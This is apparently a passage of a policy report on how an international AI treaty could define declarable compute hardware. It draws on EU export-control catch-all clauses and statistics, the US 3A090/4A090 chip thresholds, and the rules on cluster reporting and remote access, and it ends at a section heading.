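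The German manufacturer asks who will use the pumps. After some delay, the buyer names an institute that the sales manager recognises from press reports about a secret nuclear weapons programme. The company is now aware of the likely use and has to notify its export control authority. The authority may know more than the company, for example that the same institute has been trying to buy high-strength steel elsewhere. The authority requires a licence for the export and then refuses to grant it.

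If the authority had already known about the institute, it could have sent a notice as soon as it heard of the order, even if the sales manager had seen nothing odd. Notice covers cases in which the government knows more than the exporter, and the knowledge trigger covers the reverse. If the buyer tells a convincing story and the government has no information, neither trigger applies and the export is legal.

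After the refusal, the buyer can try a supplier in another country. Within the EU, if that supplier applies for a licence, the second country's authority should find the refusal in the shared records. But the new supplier needs no licence until something triggers the clause again, and a buyer who has learned from the first attempt may order the installation service this time.

Much therefore depends on the quality of companies' own checks. Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges and Good Practices in the Implementation*, gathered information from compliance officers, industry experts and licensing officials in 14 EU states and one other European country. They found that risk assessment and vague rules were problems across several industries, and that guidance for companies was often patchy. Many companies buy screening software, and they have to train their sales staff as well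 as their compliance team, though a small pump manufacturer may not have a compliance team.

### How often governments use the clause

Licences for unlisted goods make up a small part of EU export control. In 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states authorised dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion and issued 18,549 ordinary individual export licences. With the report, the Commission published national figures for unlisted items, which add up to 161 licences worth about €263 million, or one for every 115 ordinary individual licences. Spain and Luxembourg marked the category "not applicable", so the total may be slightly too low.

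States' use of these licences varied widely:

| State | Ordinary individual licences, 2024 | Licences for unlisted items, 2024 | Value of licences for unlisted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 526 | 48 | €12.5 million |
| Latvia | 94 | 22 | €3.1 million |
| Poland | 199 | 16 | €29.0 million |
| France | 2,952 | 13 | €137.1 million |
| Slovakia | 28 | 12 | €63.4 million |
| Germany | 5,924 | 0 | €0 |

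Germany issued almost a third of the EU's ordinary individual licences and reported none for unlisted items. German officials may still have used the catch-all clause, because licence figures mostly record sales that governments examined and then allowed. There is no licence to count if an authority refuses a sale, if the exporter gives up after receiving a notice, or if a company reports a suspicion and the authority replies that no licence is necessary.

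Refusals would be better evidence, but the Commission's annual report combines those for listed and unlisted items into one total of 487 denials in 2024, worth €0.2 billion. The enforcement figures also cover the whole regulation. Member states had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering the controls and carried out 1,353 compliance audits. They recorded 270 infringements, up from 192 the year before, and imposed 144 penalties.

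The report also gives a figure of €3.2 billion for individual licences for "other/non-listed items", or 9% of the value of all individual licences. This makes the catch-all look much bigger than it is, because most of the total seems to come from national control lists. Licences under national control measures, nearly all of them French or Spanish by value, were worth about €2.95 billion, and adding the €263 million for unlisted items gives €3.21 billion. For goods outside the common EU list, governments covered about 11 times as much trade by value under national measures as through case-by-case licences for unlisted items.

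Recent changes also suggest that governments prefer lists when they can already name the technology. According to Wikborg Rein, France has extended its national controls to quantum computers and to equipment for making advanced electronic components. In September 2025, the EU added quantum computing equipment and high-performance computing components to its common list. A catch-all remains useful for goods that officials haven't thought of, and for ordinary goods that would be unreasonable to list, such as small pumps.

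The EU has had to add more support for its catch-all clause on cyber-surveillance. The term "cyber-surveillance" covers both listed and unlisted products, and an expert group of member states and the Commission decides case by case whether an unlisted product fits the definition. In October 2024, the Commission published guidelines that take exporters through the checks step by step. Member states received 320 applications for cyber-surveillance exports that year, granted 293 licences and refused 13. These figures include listed products, so they do not show how many applications involved unlisted ones.

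### One regulation, different duties

EU exporters all work under the same regulation, but their duties depend on where they are based. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), published in May, shows that 16 member states have adopted the stricter suspicion rule and 11 have not. The 16 include Italy, Sweden, Austria and Czechia. Belgium is a partial case, because the rule applies in Flanders and Wallonia but the note cites no equivalent for Brussels. The 11, which include Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland, issued about two-thirds of the EU's ordinary individual export licences in 2024.

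More states report having the rule than a few years ago. WorldECR's *EU charts Member State implementation of new dual-use regulation measures* (2022) described only a few states as having it and named seven as examples. One of them, the Netherlands, is now among the 11 without it. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, since Italy was not among the seven even though its law in the 2026 note has been in force since 2018.

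It is hard to tell whether the suspicion rule makes much difference. The 15 states that have it and gave figures issued 112 licences for unlisted items in 2024, compared with 49 in the ten other states that gave figures. But Czechia issued 48 of the 112. Excluding Czechia, states with the rule averaged 4.6 licences and states without it averaged 4.9. The comparison is rough because the laws were listed in 2026, the licences are from 2024, and some of the laws changed in between. The rule could also work mainly by making companies turn down doubtful orders, which would not appear in licence data.

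The differences are greater for brokers, who arrange sales between foreign countries. The regulation lets states extend brokering controls to unlisted goods, and the Official Journal of the European Union lists 15 states that have done so. In Austria and Croatia, the extension applies only after an official notice. Spain and Ireland require an authorisation if the goods are or may be intended for a forbidden use, and the summaries of their laws mention no notice. A broker could reasonably have trouble telling which goods Estonia's rule covers, since it applies to goods that have the characteristics of strategic goods because of their end use, end user, or public security or human rights considerations.

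The Netherlands has added a much simpler rule for Iraq. Anyone brokering any of 37 named chemicals to that country needs an authorisation, whoever the buyer is. Brokers can quickly check the chemical and the destination, and they don't have to judge what the chemical will be used for.

These differences arose even though the states had a common regulation, regular meetings of licensing officials and a shared database of refusals. If an AI treaty copied the NSG's formula and left implementation to national practice, its parties would probably differ more. Two states with similar data centres could then submit very different declarations, each correct under that state's reading of the formula.

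### What would carry over to a declaration

A treaty could easily reuse the wording of export catch-alls by requiring states to declare unlisted hardware that is or may be intended, in its entirety or in part, for training advanced AI models. The wording works in export control because two parties with different information and different interests look at the same sale, and that would be harder to reproduce. An exporter that is unsure can question the customer and then ask its government, whose answer settles the matter. A state preparing a declaration has no customer to question and no higher authority to ask. A ministry that suspects a cluster on its territory is declarable may prefer not to investigate.

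A treaty could give states a body to consult when they are unsure whether to declare something. The IAEA already advises states to consult it informally about research projects that raise this question, and an AI verifier could do the same for hardware. A standing group of experts, like the EU's group on cyber-surveillance, could rule on new types of chip. This would help states that want to comply, but a state that wanted to hide a cluster would not ask.

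A notice trigger would transfer less well. A licensing authority can send a notice because it has customs records and intelligence, and exporters obey because it can stop the goods and prosecute the company. A verifier would learn about a state's hardware largely from the state's own declarations. It could use satellite images, trade data or tips from other governments to identify a site and notify the state that it is declarable, but it could not prosecute a state that disagreed. Notices about a type of hardware, like the one covering future NVIDIA chips, would in effect be quick additions to the list. They seem more practical because the verifier would need only technical information to issue them.

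Within each state, most export-control catch-all mechanisms could work as they do now. A cloud provider can question its customers and consult a ministry, so national law could require it to report any customer it knows or suspects is training a model above the treaty's limit. The ministry could also send notices to particular operators. The reliability of the declaration would then depend on the government's willingness to use these powers. In export control, the government's interests often conflict with those of the exporter, who wants the sale, but with a national AI project, the ministry and the company may both want to keep the cluster out of the declaration.

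Export catch-alls also have a more modest aim. Each dangerous sale they stop is a gain, so a licensing authority can consider the clause worthwhile without knowing how many sales it missed. Nobody knows how many unlisted shipments in 2024 should have had a licence, so there is no total to compare with the EU's 161. A verifier judging whether a declaration is complete would need an estimate of what was missed, and three decades of catch-all licensing have not produced a method for estimating it.

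## What would a closed list of AI hardware say?

A closed list would give officials a fixed set of goods to count, which a catch-all clause does not, if its drafters can describe AI hardware precisely enough for an engineer to apply the description. The closest model in use is a pair of US export control entries, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain those chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the US criteria to define an AI chip. It notes that the US has already had to revise those criteria, because it is hard to write a definition that stays accurate as companies change how they make and use chips.

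### The entry now in force

The current thresholds are in the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025, and later rules do not appear to have changed them. The Bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (April 2026) replaced one date in a note about chip designers. The summary of its November 2026 rule on data centres, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, lists new licence requirements but no new thresholds. Morrison Foerster describe the new data-centre control as applying to items in 3A090, 4A090 and related entries.

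The entry combines TPP with performance density, the TPP per square millimetre of die. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and one packaged chip can hold several. Only logic dies made with non-planar transistors count. These are the three-dimensional transistors that advanced factories produce. The H100's die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,840 ÷ 814, or about 19.5.

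The entry has an upper and a lower tier, which require licences for different destinations. A chip's licence requirement also depends on whether it is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

| TPP | Data-centre chip | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Upper tier if density is at least 5.92; lower tier if it is at least 1.6 | Not covered |
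| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | Upper tier if density is at least 5.92; lower tier if it is at least 3.2 | Not covered |
| Under 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered |

The data-centre test keeps the less powerful chips used in gaming computers and cars off the list. It resembles the nuclear phrase "especially designed or prepared", since it depends partly on what the maker intended. But marketing is easier to check than intent, because it leaves evidence such as a brochure recommending the chip for servers.

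Entry 4A090 extends the control from chips to computers, and several other entries extend it to related equipment. These entries cover computers and devices that contain a chip meeting the 3A090 thresholds. US officials once covered the related equipment with a small catch-all within the closed list, a general phrase that included any other item on the list that met or exceeded the thresholds. In October 2023, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that phrase with specific paragraphs in nine entries.

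A treaty that used both entries would need a rule against double counting. An eight-chip H100 server is one item under 4A090, and its chips are eight items under 3A090. The chips have a combined TPP of 126,720, and a state that declared the server and the chips separately would report twice that.

### Real chips on either side of the line

The TPP figures below for the Chinese chips and the H20 come from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, a news explainer based on analysts' reports. The figure for the gaming card is calculated from NVIDIA's published speed.

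| Chip | TPP | Result under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 15,840 | Upper tier |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | Upper tier |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 (gaming card) | about 5,285 | Upper tier |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 5,120 | Upper tier |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 4,493 | Upper or lower tier, depending on die area |
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | Not covered |

The Siyuan 590 is a data-centre chip with a TPP below 4,800, so its classification depends on its density and so on its die area. If its logic dies cover less than about 759 square millimetres, its density is above 5.92 and it belongs in the upper tier. With larger dies, it belongs in the lower tier. It would fall outside the entry only if its dies covered more than 2,800 square millimetres, over three times the area of the H100's die.

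The H20 falls just below the list's thresholds. Its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400, and its performance density is about 2.9, where a chip with its TPP would need 3.2 to be listed. NVIDIA designed it to comply with the thresholds, but the US government later required a licence to export it to China. A treaty with a closed list and no similar power to cover unlisted chips would leave the H20 undeclared.

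People who discuss "the threshold" don't always mean the same one. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the H200 at almost ten times the current TPP thresholds, but its TPP is only 3.3 times the 4,800 needed for automatic coverage. The higher ratio matches the lowest TPP in the entry, 1,600, which applies only to data-centre chips with high density. A treaty with a single threshold would be easier to explain, but would not distinguish a small dense chip from a large slow one.

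### A second test, with memory

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began using another pair of measurements to decide how to review applications to export listed chips from the US to users in China and Macau. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse these applications. They now consider an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if the exporter meets several other conditions. The change did not affect which chips are on the list.

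Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory. The Institute for Progress explains that processing power usually limits how fast a chip can train a model, while memory bandwidth usually limits how fast it can run a trained one, which is called inference. TPP alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a chip handles inference.

The bureau's definition counts memory both inside the chip's package and elsewhere on the board. If the chip reaches some memory over a network link, the maker may count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth instead, but can't leave it out of both totals.

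The H200 passes both tests, with a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The rule also lists AMD's MI325X as passing. The decision about the H200 seems to have come before the thresholds, which followed in January after news broke in December 2025 that the Commerce Department would allow its export. Treaty negotiators may also agree first on the products they want to cover and then look for measurements that fit.

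The B30A, a chip that NVIDIA proposed for China, shows that the result can depend heavily on which measure is used. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, so the B30A has about 4,000 gigabytes per second and passes the bandwidth test. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* describes the B30A as more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. If that ratio refers to TPP, the B30A scores over 28,000 and fails the TPP test.

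But the score probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's B300, which is reportedly twice as powerful as the B30A, performs three times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8 bits. Each 4-bit operation counts half as much, so the 4-bit TPP is 1.5 times the 8-bit TPP. If the same holds for the B30A, its 8-bit TPP is about 19,000, which is under the limit. The formula uses a chip's highest score, however, so the 4-bit TPP is the one that counts. Yet in December 2025, the Institute for Progress knew of no leading company that was training large models in a way that gained from 4-bit arithmetic. Using the highest score prevents a maker from choosing a format that gives a lower one, but it can overstate what a chip contributes to current work.

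If current trends continue, new chips will also exceed a fixed TPP limit well before they reach a bandwidth limit set at the same time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth have taken more than three years to double. At those rates, speed would grow about elevenfold in five years and bandwidth less than threefold.

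### Naming chips or measuring them

A treaty body can add a new chip to a list of named products only if it knows the chip exists, and it may not know about chips that a company makes only for its own data centres.

Under a parametric entry, the maker can classify a new chip on the day of its release by applying the formula. The US version uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims. Companies that sell chips have a commercial reason to advertise high speeds, which makes their claims useful to regulators. A state-backed maker that wanted to avoid a declaration might instead publish a low figure or none.

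A possible remedy is independent testing, which the January 2026 rule requires. Before any shipment leaves the US, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications. The laboratory may test a sample it chooses, and can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale. A treaty verifier could test a few chips of each declared model in the same way, if the state gave it access.

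A declaration form for named products would need only the model, quantity, location and owner. Asking for measurements would add more columns, most of which US licence applications already contain. Applicants must give the Bureau of Industry and Security the total TPP of each item on the form. For chips covered by the January rule, they must also supply the memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of links to other chips, the amount of memory in the package and the peak power consumption. They must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, which would expose a maker that altered a chip but kept its name.

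A line in such a declaration might list 2,000 NVIDIA H200s in 250 servers, with a TPP of 15,840 per chip and 31,680,000 in total, memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second per chip, the site, and the owner. For less powerful chips, the declaration would also have to include the die area, which the January rule doesn't require.

An operator with no lawyer could apply the 3A090 thresholds in four steps, assuming that the treaty treated both tiers alike:

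1. Find the chip's TPP. If it is 4,800 or more, declare the chip.
2. If the TPP is under 1,600, there is nothing to declare.
3. If it is in between, check whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. If not, there is nothing to declare.
4. If so, divide the TPP by the die area. Declare the chip if the result is at least 3.2, or at least 1.6 for a chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more.

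The first two steps need one number, which anyone can calculate from a good datasheet. The third may need some judgement. The fourth is the hardest for a small operator, because datasheets often omit the die area and the operator has to know which dies count.

A verifier could spare most operators this work by publishing a table of results for common chip models. Operators would then look up a product name, as they would under a named list, but they would still have to declare a chip missing from the table if it met the thresholds.

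### Hard cases

Gaming cards create problems on both sides of the 4,800 line. The RTX 4090 is above it, so the entry covers the card even though NVIDIA sells it to gamers. US rules soften this by allowing certain licence exceptions for powerful chips not meant for data centres. Without a similar exception, a declaration rule would cover far too much, because a state would have to find every such card in private homes.

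Below the line, the list includes too little. Suppose a company makes two cards from the same 300-square-millimetre die, each with a TPP of 2,400 and therefore a density of 8. The server version belongs in the upper tier, but the gaming version isn't covered. Ten thousand of the gaming cards would have the combined TPP of about 1,500 H100s, and a state could leave all of them out of its declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a verification regime would face major problems if people learned to pool gaming cards for training, as they have already pooled computers to mine cryptocurrency. It says whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice large collections, which would be a check from outside the list.

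Chips that companies design for their own use fit the entry better. The entry's notes mention TPUs and other application-specific chips by type, and the words "designed or marketed" cover a data-centre chip that its maker never offers for sale. The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips as an example of a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. This implies a TPP of more than 7,920 per chip, well over the threshold. On paper, the entry covers about the right chips, but a purely internal chip may have no public datasheet, so a treaty would have to require the designer to calculate and disclose its TPP.

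The entry also handles the main Chinese accelerators reasonably well, since all three in the table are on the list. If anything, TPP overstates their performance, because it measures theoretical speed. The 910C's TPP is 76% of the H200's, but the Institute for Progress considers Huawei's chips less reliable and their software prone to malfunction. This hardly matters for deciding whether to declare a chip. It would matter more if the treaty capped a state's total TPP, since China could object that its chips used up the allowance without delivering the performance.

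The list covers too few chips specialised in inference. The H20 has about 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 3,200 for the 910C, so it may well be the better chip for running large models. Yet the entry covers the 910C and not the H20. A designer could go further and combine modest processing power with very fast memory. The January bandwidth limit doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only to chips that 3A090 already covers. A treaty could make high memory bandwidth a separate ground for declaring a data-centre chip, whatever its TPP.

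General-purpose processors are mostly off the list today because of their low performance rather than their type. The entry covers any integrated circuit with digital processing units, and its list of examples isn't exhaustive. A laptop processor that performs 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 400. If laptop chips improved as quickly as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have, this one's successors would reach 4,800 in about five years, and the data-centre test would no longer exclude them, though they may well improve more slowly. Server processors could reach the list sooner, since the lower thresholds for data-centre chips apply to them. A fixed entry would therefore cover more and more ordinary processors unless somebody raised the thresholds.

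Unmounted dies are the most awkward case. After a factory cuts a die from its silicon wafer, another plant may package it with memory, and only then is it a finished product with a datasheet. The H100 and H200 use the same type of die, and the H20 is a downgraded chip from the same family. A state with 1,000 bare dies could describe them as future H200s, with a TPP of 15,840 each, or as future H20s, which it wouldn't have to declare. US rules limit this ambiguity by presuming that many advanced chips leaving a factory are on the list. Without such a rule, a list based on finished products would cover too little. A treaty that copied only the processor thresholds in 3A090 would also miss stockpiles of fast memory stacks waiting for assembly, which another part of 3A090 covers as separate goods.

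### A definition left to an annex

The draft treaty on the book's website defines AI chips by function, as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations", and doesn't set a threshold for individual chips. A note in brackets leaves the precise definition to an annex that nobody has yet written. The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents counts only AI chips, so the annex would determine which chips the limit covers.

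The working definition is open-ended. It includes GPUs as a class, and it may include hardware that wasn't designed for AI if people can effectively repurpose it. A gaming GPU fails the primary-purpose test but could meet either of the other two. The only firm technical limit is that an AI chip must be made with a process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres, which dates from around 2011. This excludes very old designs but does little to separate AI chips from phone chips.

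Notes on the If Anyone Builds It website suggest two features that could distinguish current AI chips from other chips: large amounts of high-bandwidth memory stacked close to the processor, and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors could check the hardware for these features without relying on the maker's speed claims. However, gaming cards generally use a different kind of memory, so an annex that required high-bandwidth memory would leave them out. Chip designs are also expected to change, according to the notes.

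One of the draft's authors has said that the line between AI chips and consumer hardware was deliberately left for a future technical body to draw. The author expected the treaty to cover the powerful desktop GPUs that NVIDIA markets for AI, and thought that a ban on top consumer cards would be bearable but a ban on consumer laptops would be very costly or impossible. The author held these views weakly. On present figures, a threshold of 4,800 TPP would roughly fit these views, because the RTX 4090 is above it and the 400-TPP laptop processor is far below it.

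## What would a catch-all for AI compute say?

A threshold for individual chips misses 10,000 gaming cards in one building if each card is below it. A catch-all clause could cover those cards based on either their combined computing power or what the operator uses them for. Three texts since 2023 use combined computing power: a draft treaty, a US reporting duty that no longer exists, and a US export rule. There is less precedent for a clause based on use. The closest example is a US policy statement from May 2025, in which purpose is one of several conditions.

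### The covered chip cluster

The 2025 draft treaty defines a "covered chip cluster" as a group of AI chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents. Two eight-chip H100 servers come to exactly 16, so they fall outside the definition.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose uses the same threshold and bans larger concentrations of chips outside monitored facilities. An accurate count therefore matters more than it would under a simple duty to declare, because an operator who miscounted would have a prohibited cluster, not just an incorrect declaration.

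The same agreement bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits help explain why the cluster threshold is so low. If chips achieve 40% of their peak speed during training, sixteen H100s would perform about 16 × 990 trillion × 0.4, or 6.3 × 10^15, operations per second. At that speed they would need five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a group of chips just small enough to escape the definition is almost useless for a banned run. But the same group could reach 10^22 operations, where the approval requirement begins, in only 18 days.

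The draft treaty groups chips into one cluster by location, bandwidth or shared work. Under the location test, the simplest of the three, chips that are "physically co-located" belong together even if no cable connects them. The draft doesn't define the phrase, though one of its examples refers to servers in the same building. Many companies rent space in shared data centres, so three tenants with one eight-chip H100 server each would together have a covered cluster of 24 chips, even though none of them has a covered cluster of its own. National law would have to make somebody responsible for noticing such clusters, probably the owner of the building, who may not know what chips the tenants have installed.

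Bandwidth can join chips in different buildings, and the limit of 25 gigabits per second in total is low. An H100 server commonly has eight network ports that carry 400 gigabits per second each, so one cable between two such servers can carry 16 times the limit. Even an ordinary office might exceed it, because 26 desktop computers with connections of one gigabit per second each arguably have a combined bandwidth of 26 gigabits per second.

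Counting chips together when they work on the same task covers most of the remaining cases, such as chips in distant cities that train a model together over slow connections. Two groups of chips count separately only if they are in different places, have slow connections between them and work on different tasks.

The wording is also unclear about whether the chips must be connected. The definition covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the threshold, and the first half of that phrase doesn't require a connection. A literal reading would count 17 H100s in 17 cities as a covered chip cluster. The drafters presumably didn't intend this, since they would have had no reason to define a networked cluster if every set of chips counted. But a state with a few dozen scattered chips would want the text to make this clear.

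### The US reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly had a domestic reporting duty that was closer to a declaration than export licensing is. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 instructed the Commerce Department to make companies report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power.

The order included a temporary definition of a large cluster until the department wrote its own. The machines had to be in a single data centre, have network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI". A cluster had to meet all three conditions, whereas any one of the draft treaty's three links is enough. Two large data centres in different cities would have counted separately, however fast the connection between them.

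The order counted operations without adjusting for bit length, which made its threshold ambiguous. Reaching 10^20 would take about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits but about 50,500 at 8 bits, because the chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. A company with 70,000 H100s could have argued that it was either above or below the threshold. TPP avoids this problem because the H100's TPP is the same in both formats.

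The words "for training AI" could also describe either the machines' potential speed if used for training or a limit on theduty, so that it covered only clusters actually used for training. The word "theoretical" favours the first reading. Under the second, the order would have combined an aggregate clause with an end-use clause, and a company could have avoided reporting a huge cluster by using it only to run finished models.

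In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. There is therefore no record of how companies would have coped with regular reporting, or how often they and officials would have disagreed about the boundaries of a cluster.

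The order was a true catch-all. Unlike the later US rule, it counted machines without reference to a list of chips, so a cluster of chips that no export list covered would have counted in full.

### The US rule of November 2026

Section 744.24 of the US Export Administration Regulations took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule that introduced it uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.

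The section addresses a gap between the rules for buying chips and those for renting them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or whose ultimate parent is based there. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), this applies even if the company receives the chips elsewhere. But the bureau concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. A data centre could therefore give a foreign company remote access to chips that would have needed a licence to ship to it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule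 aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

As Morrison Foerster describe the section, an exporter needs a licence when these conditions are met:

- The item is a chip in 3A090, a computer in 4A090, or a related listed item. The fast memory stacks in 3A090 are an exception.
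- The exporter knows, at the time of the transaction, that the item will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to or for companies based in the countries above, or companies whose ultimate parent is based there.
- "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate.

The requirement applies to data centres anywhere, and to resale and transfers within a country as well as exports. The bureau considers applications case by case.

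The threshold is about 758 H100s, some 47 times as high as the draft treaty's. Those chips would cost roughly $24 million at the price Scher and colleagues estimate for 2025. The threshold applies to the computing power that the data centre provides to these customers, not to the data centre's size. An operator with 100,000 H100s can therefore rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold, while an operator with 800 would exceed it by renting all of them to such a company.

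A treaty clause based on access would also have to state whether it counts computing power for each customer or for all customers together. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one sentence to computing power provided to "an entity" and in another to computing power provided to "companies". Suppose that two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre. Each has about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 12.7 million.

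An operator must also add up the computing power it provides from "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that rents one Chinese customer 400 H100s in Norway and 400 in Japan is over the threshold only if the sites are linked. This test is looser than the draft treaty's 25 gigabits per second, because it depends on how the operator runs its sites. Two facilities could share a very fast cable and still operate independently. A facility that shares jobs with another but keeps separate data is harder to classify. The firm identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise with the bureau, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

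**Knowledge.** The exporter has to know, in the broad sense that US export law gives the word, how much computing power the data centre will provide and where its customers are based. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by a person from one of the listed countries. A data-centre operator can find most of this in its own contracts, but a company that sells servers to the operator has to rely more on what the operator tells it.

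The rule also covers later changes of use. A data centre may install its chips for local customers and start renting them to a Chinese company two years later. If this takes it above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence at that point. The duty applies even to someone who had no part in the original export, such as a company that bought the servers second-hand. A treaty could use this part of the rule most directly, because the duty covers hardware that is already in place.

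Fluctuating demand is less straightforward to handle. A customer might rent 600 H100s on most days and 900 for one week each month. Since the operator needs a licence before the use changes, a careful operator would either apply before the first 900-chip week or cap such customers at 757 chips.

The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. The bureau exempts them because it says they don't pose the same threat to national security. This exemption is the only place where the outcome depends on what the customer computes. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s to rank products, but if it moved 800 of them to training a language model, the exemption would no longer cover those 800. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a shopping assistant that uses a large language model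 to recommend products in conversation.

A cluster's purpose matters only if its operator claims the exemption. An operator who wants the exemption has a reason to keep records that support it. Under an end-use clause, the same operator would have a reason to keep as few records as possible.

The three thresholds differ enormously. The last column of the table again assumes that chips achieve 40% of their peak speed.

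| Text | Threshold in TPP | Number of H100s | Time to perform 10^24 training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 253,440 | 16 | 5 years |
| Section 744.24 | 12,000,000 | 758 | 39 days |
| 2023 order, at 16 bits | 1,600,000,000 | 101,000 | 7 hours |

The differences reflect each text's purpose. The 2023 order was meant to inform the government about the largest AI projects. It also required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which a cluster at the order's threshold could perform in about a month. The draft treaty was meant to stop such projects altogether. A single CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system with 384 Ascend 910C chips, has about 4.6 million TPP. That is 18 times the draft treaty's threshold but less than 40% of the threshold in section 744.24.

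### What counts towards the total

An aggregate clause also needs a rule about which chips to add up. Suppose an operator fills a data centre with 6,000 chips, each with a TPP of 2,300. Like the H20, they have large dies, so their performance density is too low for 3A090 to cover them. Their combined TPP is 13.8 million, equal to about 871 H100s. The data centre exceeds a threshold of 12 million if every chip counts, but its total is zero if only listed chips count.

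Under section 744.24, these chips would not need a licence in either case, because the section restricts only listed items. But in a data centre with both listed and unlisted chips, it would matter whether the unlisted ones count towards the threshold. Suppose the operator provides a Chinese customer with 700 H100s and 400 of the unlisted chips. The H100s have a combined TPP of 11,088,000, and the other chips add 920,000. The H100s would need a licence only if the unlisted chips count, which would bring the total to just over 12,000,000.

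A list can therefore limit an aggregate clause by determining which chips count towards the threshold, or which chips a state must declare once its total passes the threshold. If a treaty uses a list for either purpose, a state can accumulate any number of unlisted chips without declaring them. An aggregate threshold built on a list is a closed list with a minimum quantity, not a true catch-all. It covers less than the same list would without the threshold, because it leaves out small holdings of listed chips.

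The draft treaty's unwritten annex would determine whether the 6,000 chips count. They probably would if the annex kept the working definition's reference to hardware that people can repurpose for AI. If the annex instead set a single threshold of 4,800 TPP, the chips would not count, and "covered chip cluster" would no longer be a catch-all term.

Counting everything would include many ordinary laptops, because the working definition covers NPUs, the small AI circuits that many laptop processors now contain. One laptop with a TPP of 400 is insignificant, but 634 of them together exceed the threshold of 253,440. Chips in the same place count as one cluster, so an office building full of new laptops could be covered. A literal reading would require a state to declare thousands of offices, schools and electronics shops.

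A minimum for each chip would remove most of these. A treaty sentence with such a minimum might read:

> "Each Party shall declare every group of integrated circuits that share a site, a network or a task and have a combined total processing performance above 250,000. The total shall include every circuit with a total processing performance of 1,000 or more, whether or not Annex I lists it."

This invented sentence would cover the 6,000 chips and leave out the laptops. Strictly speaking, the minimum is a parametric entry, so it brings back a closed list. But it is much lower than the entry in 3A090, and negotiators could set it that low because small holdings would still fall below the combined threshold. Requiring the declaration of every chip above 1,000 TPP would cover a large number of privately owned gaming computers, whereas using 1,000 TPP as the minimum for counting chips toward the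 combined threshold would affect those computers only when someone had gathered many of them together.

Under this sentence, a warehouse of boxed accelerators would be declarable even though none of them is running, because chips in storage share a site. That seems right for a treaty concerned with a state's capabilities, but it would be wrong for one concerned with its current activity. The same question applies to broken chips. The sentence would also need a rule for a group of chips that grows past the threshold between two declarations.

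### Training and running as triggers

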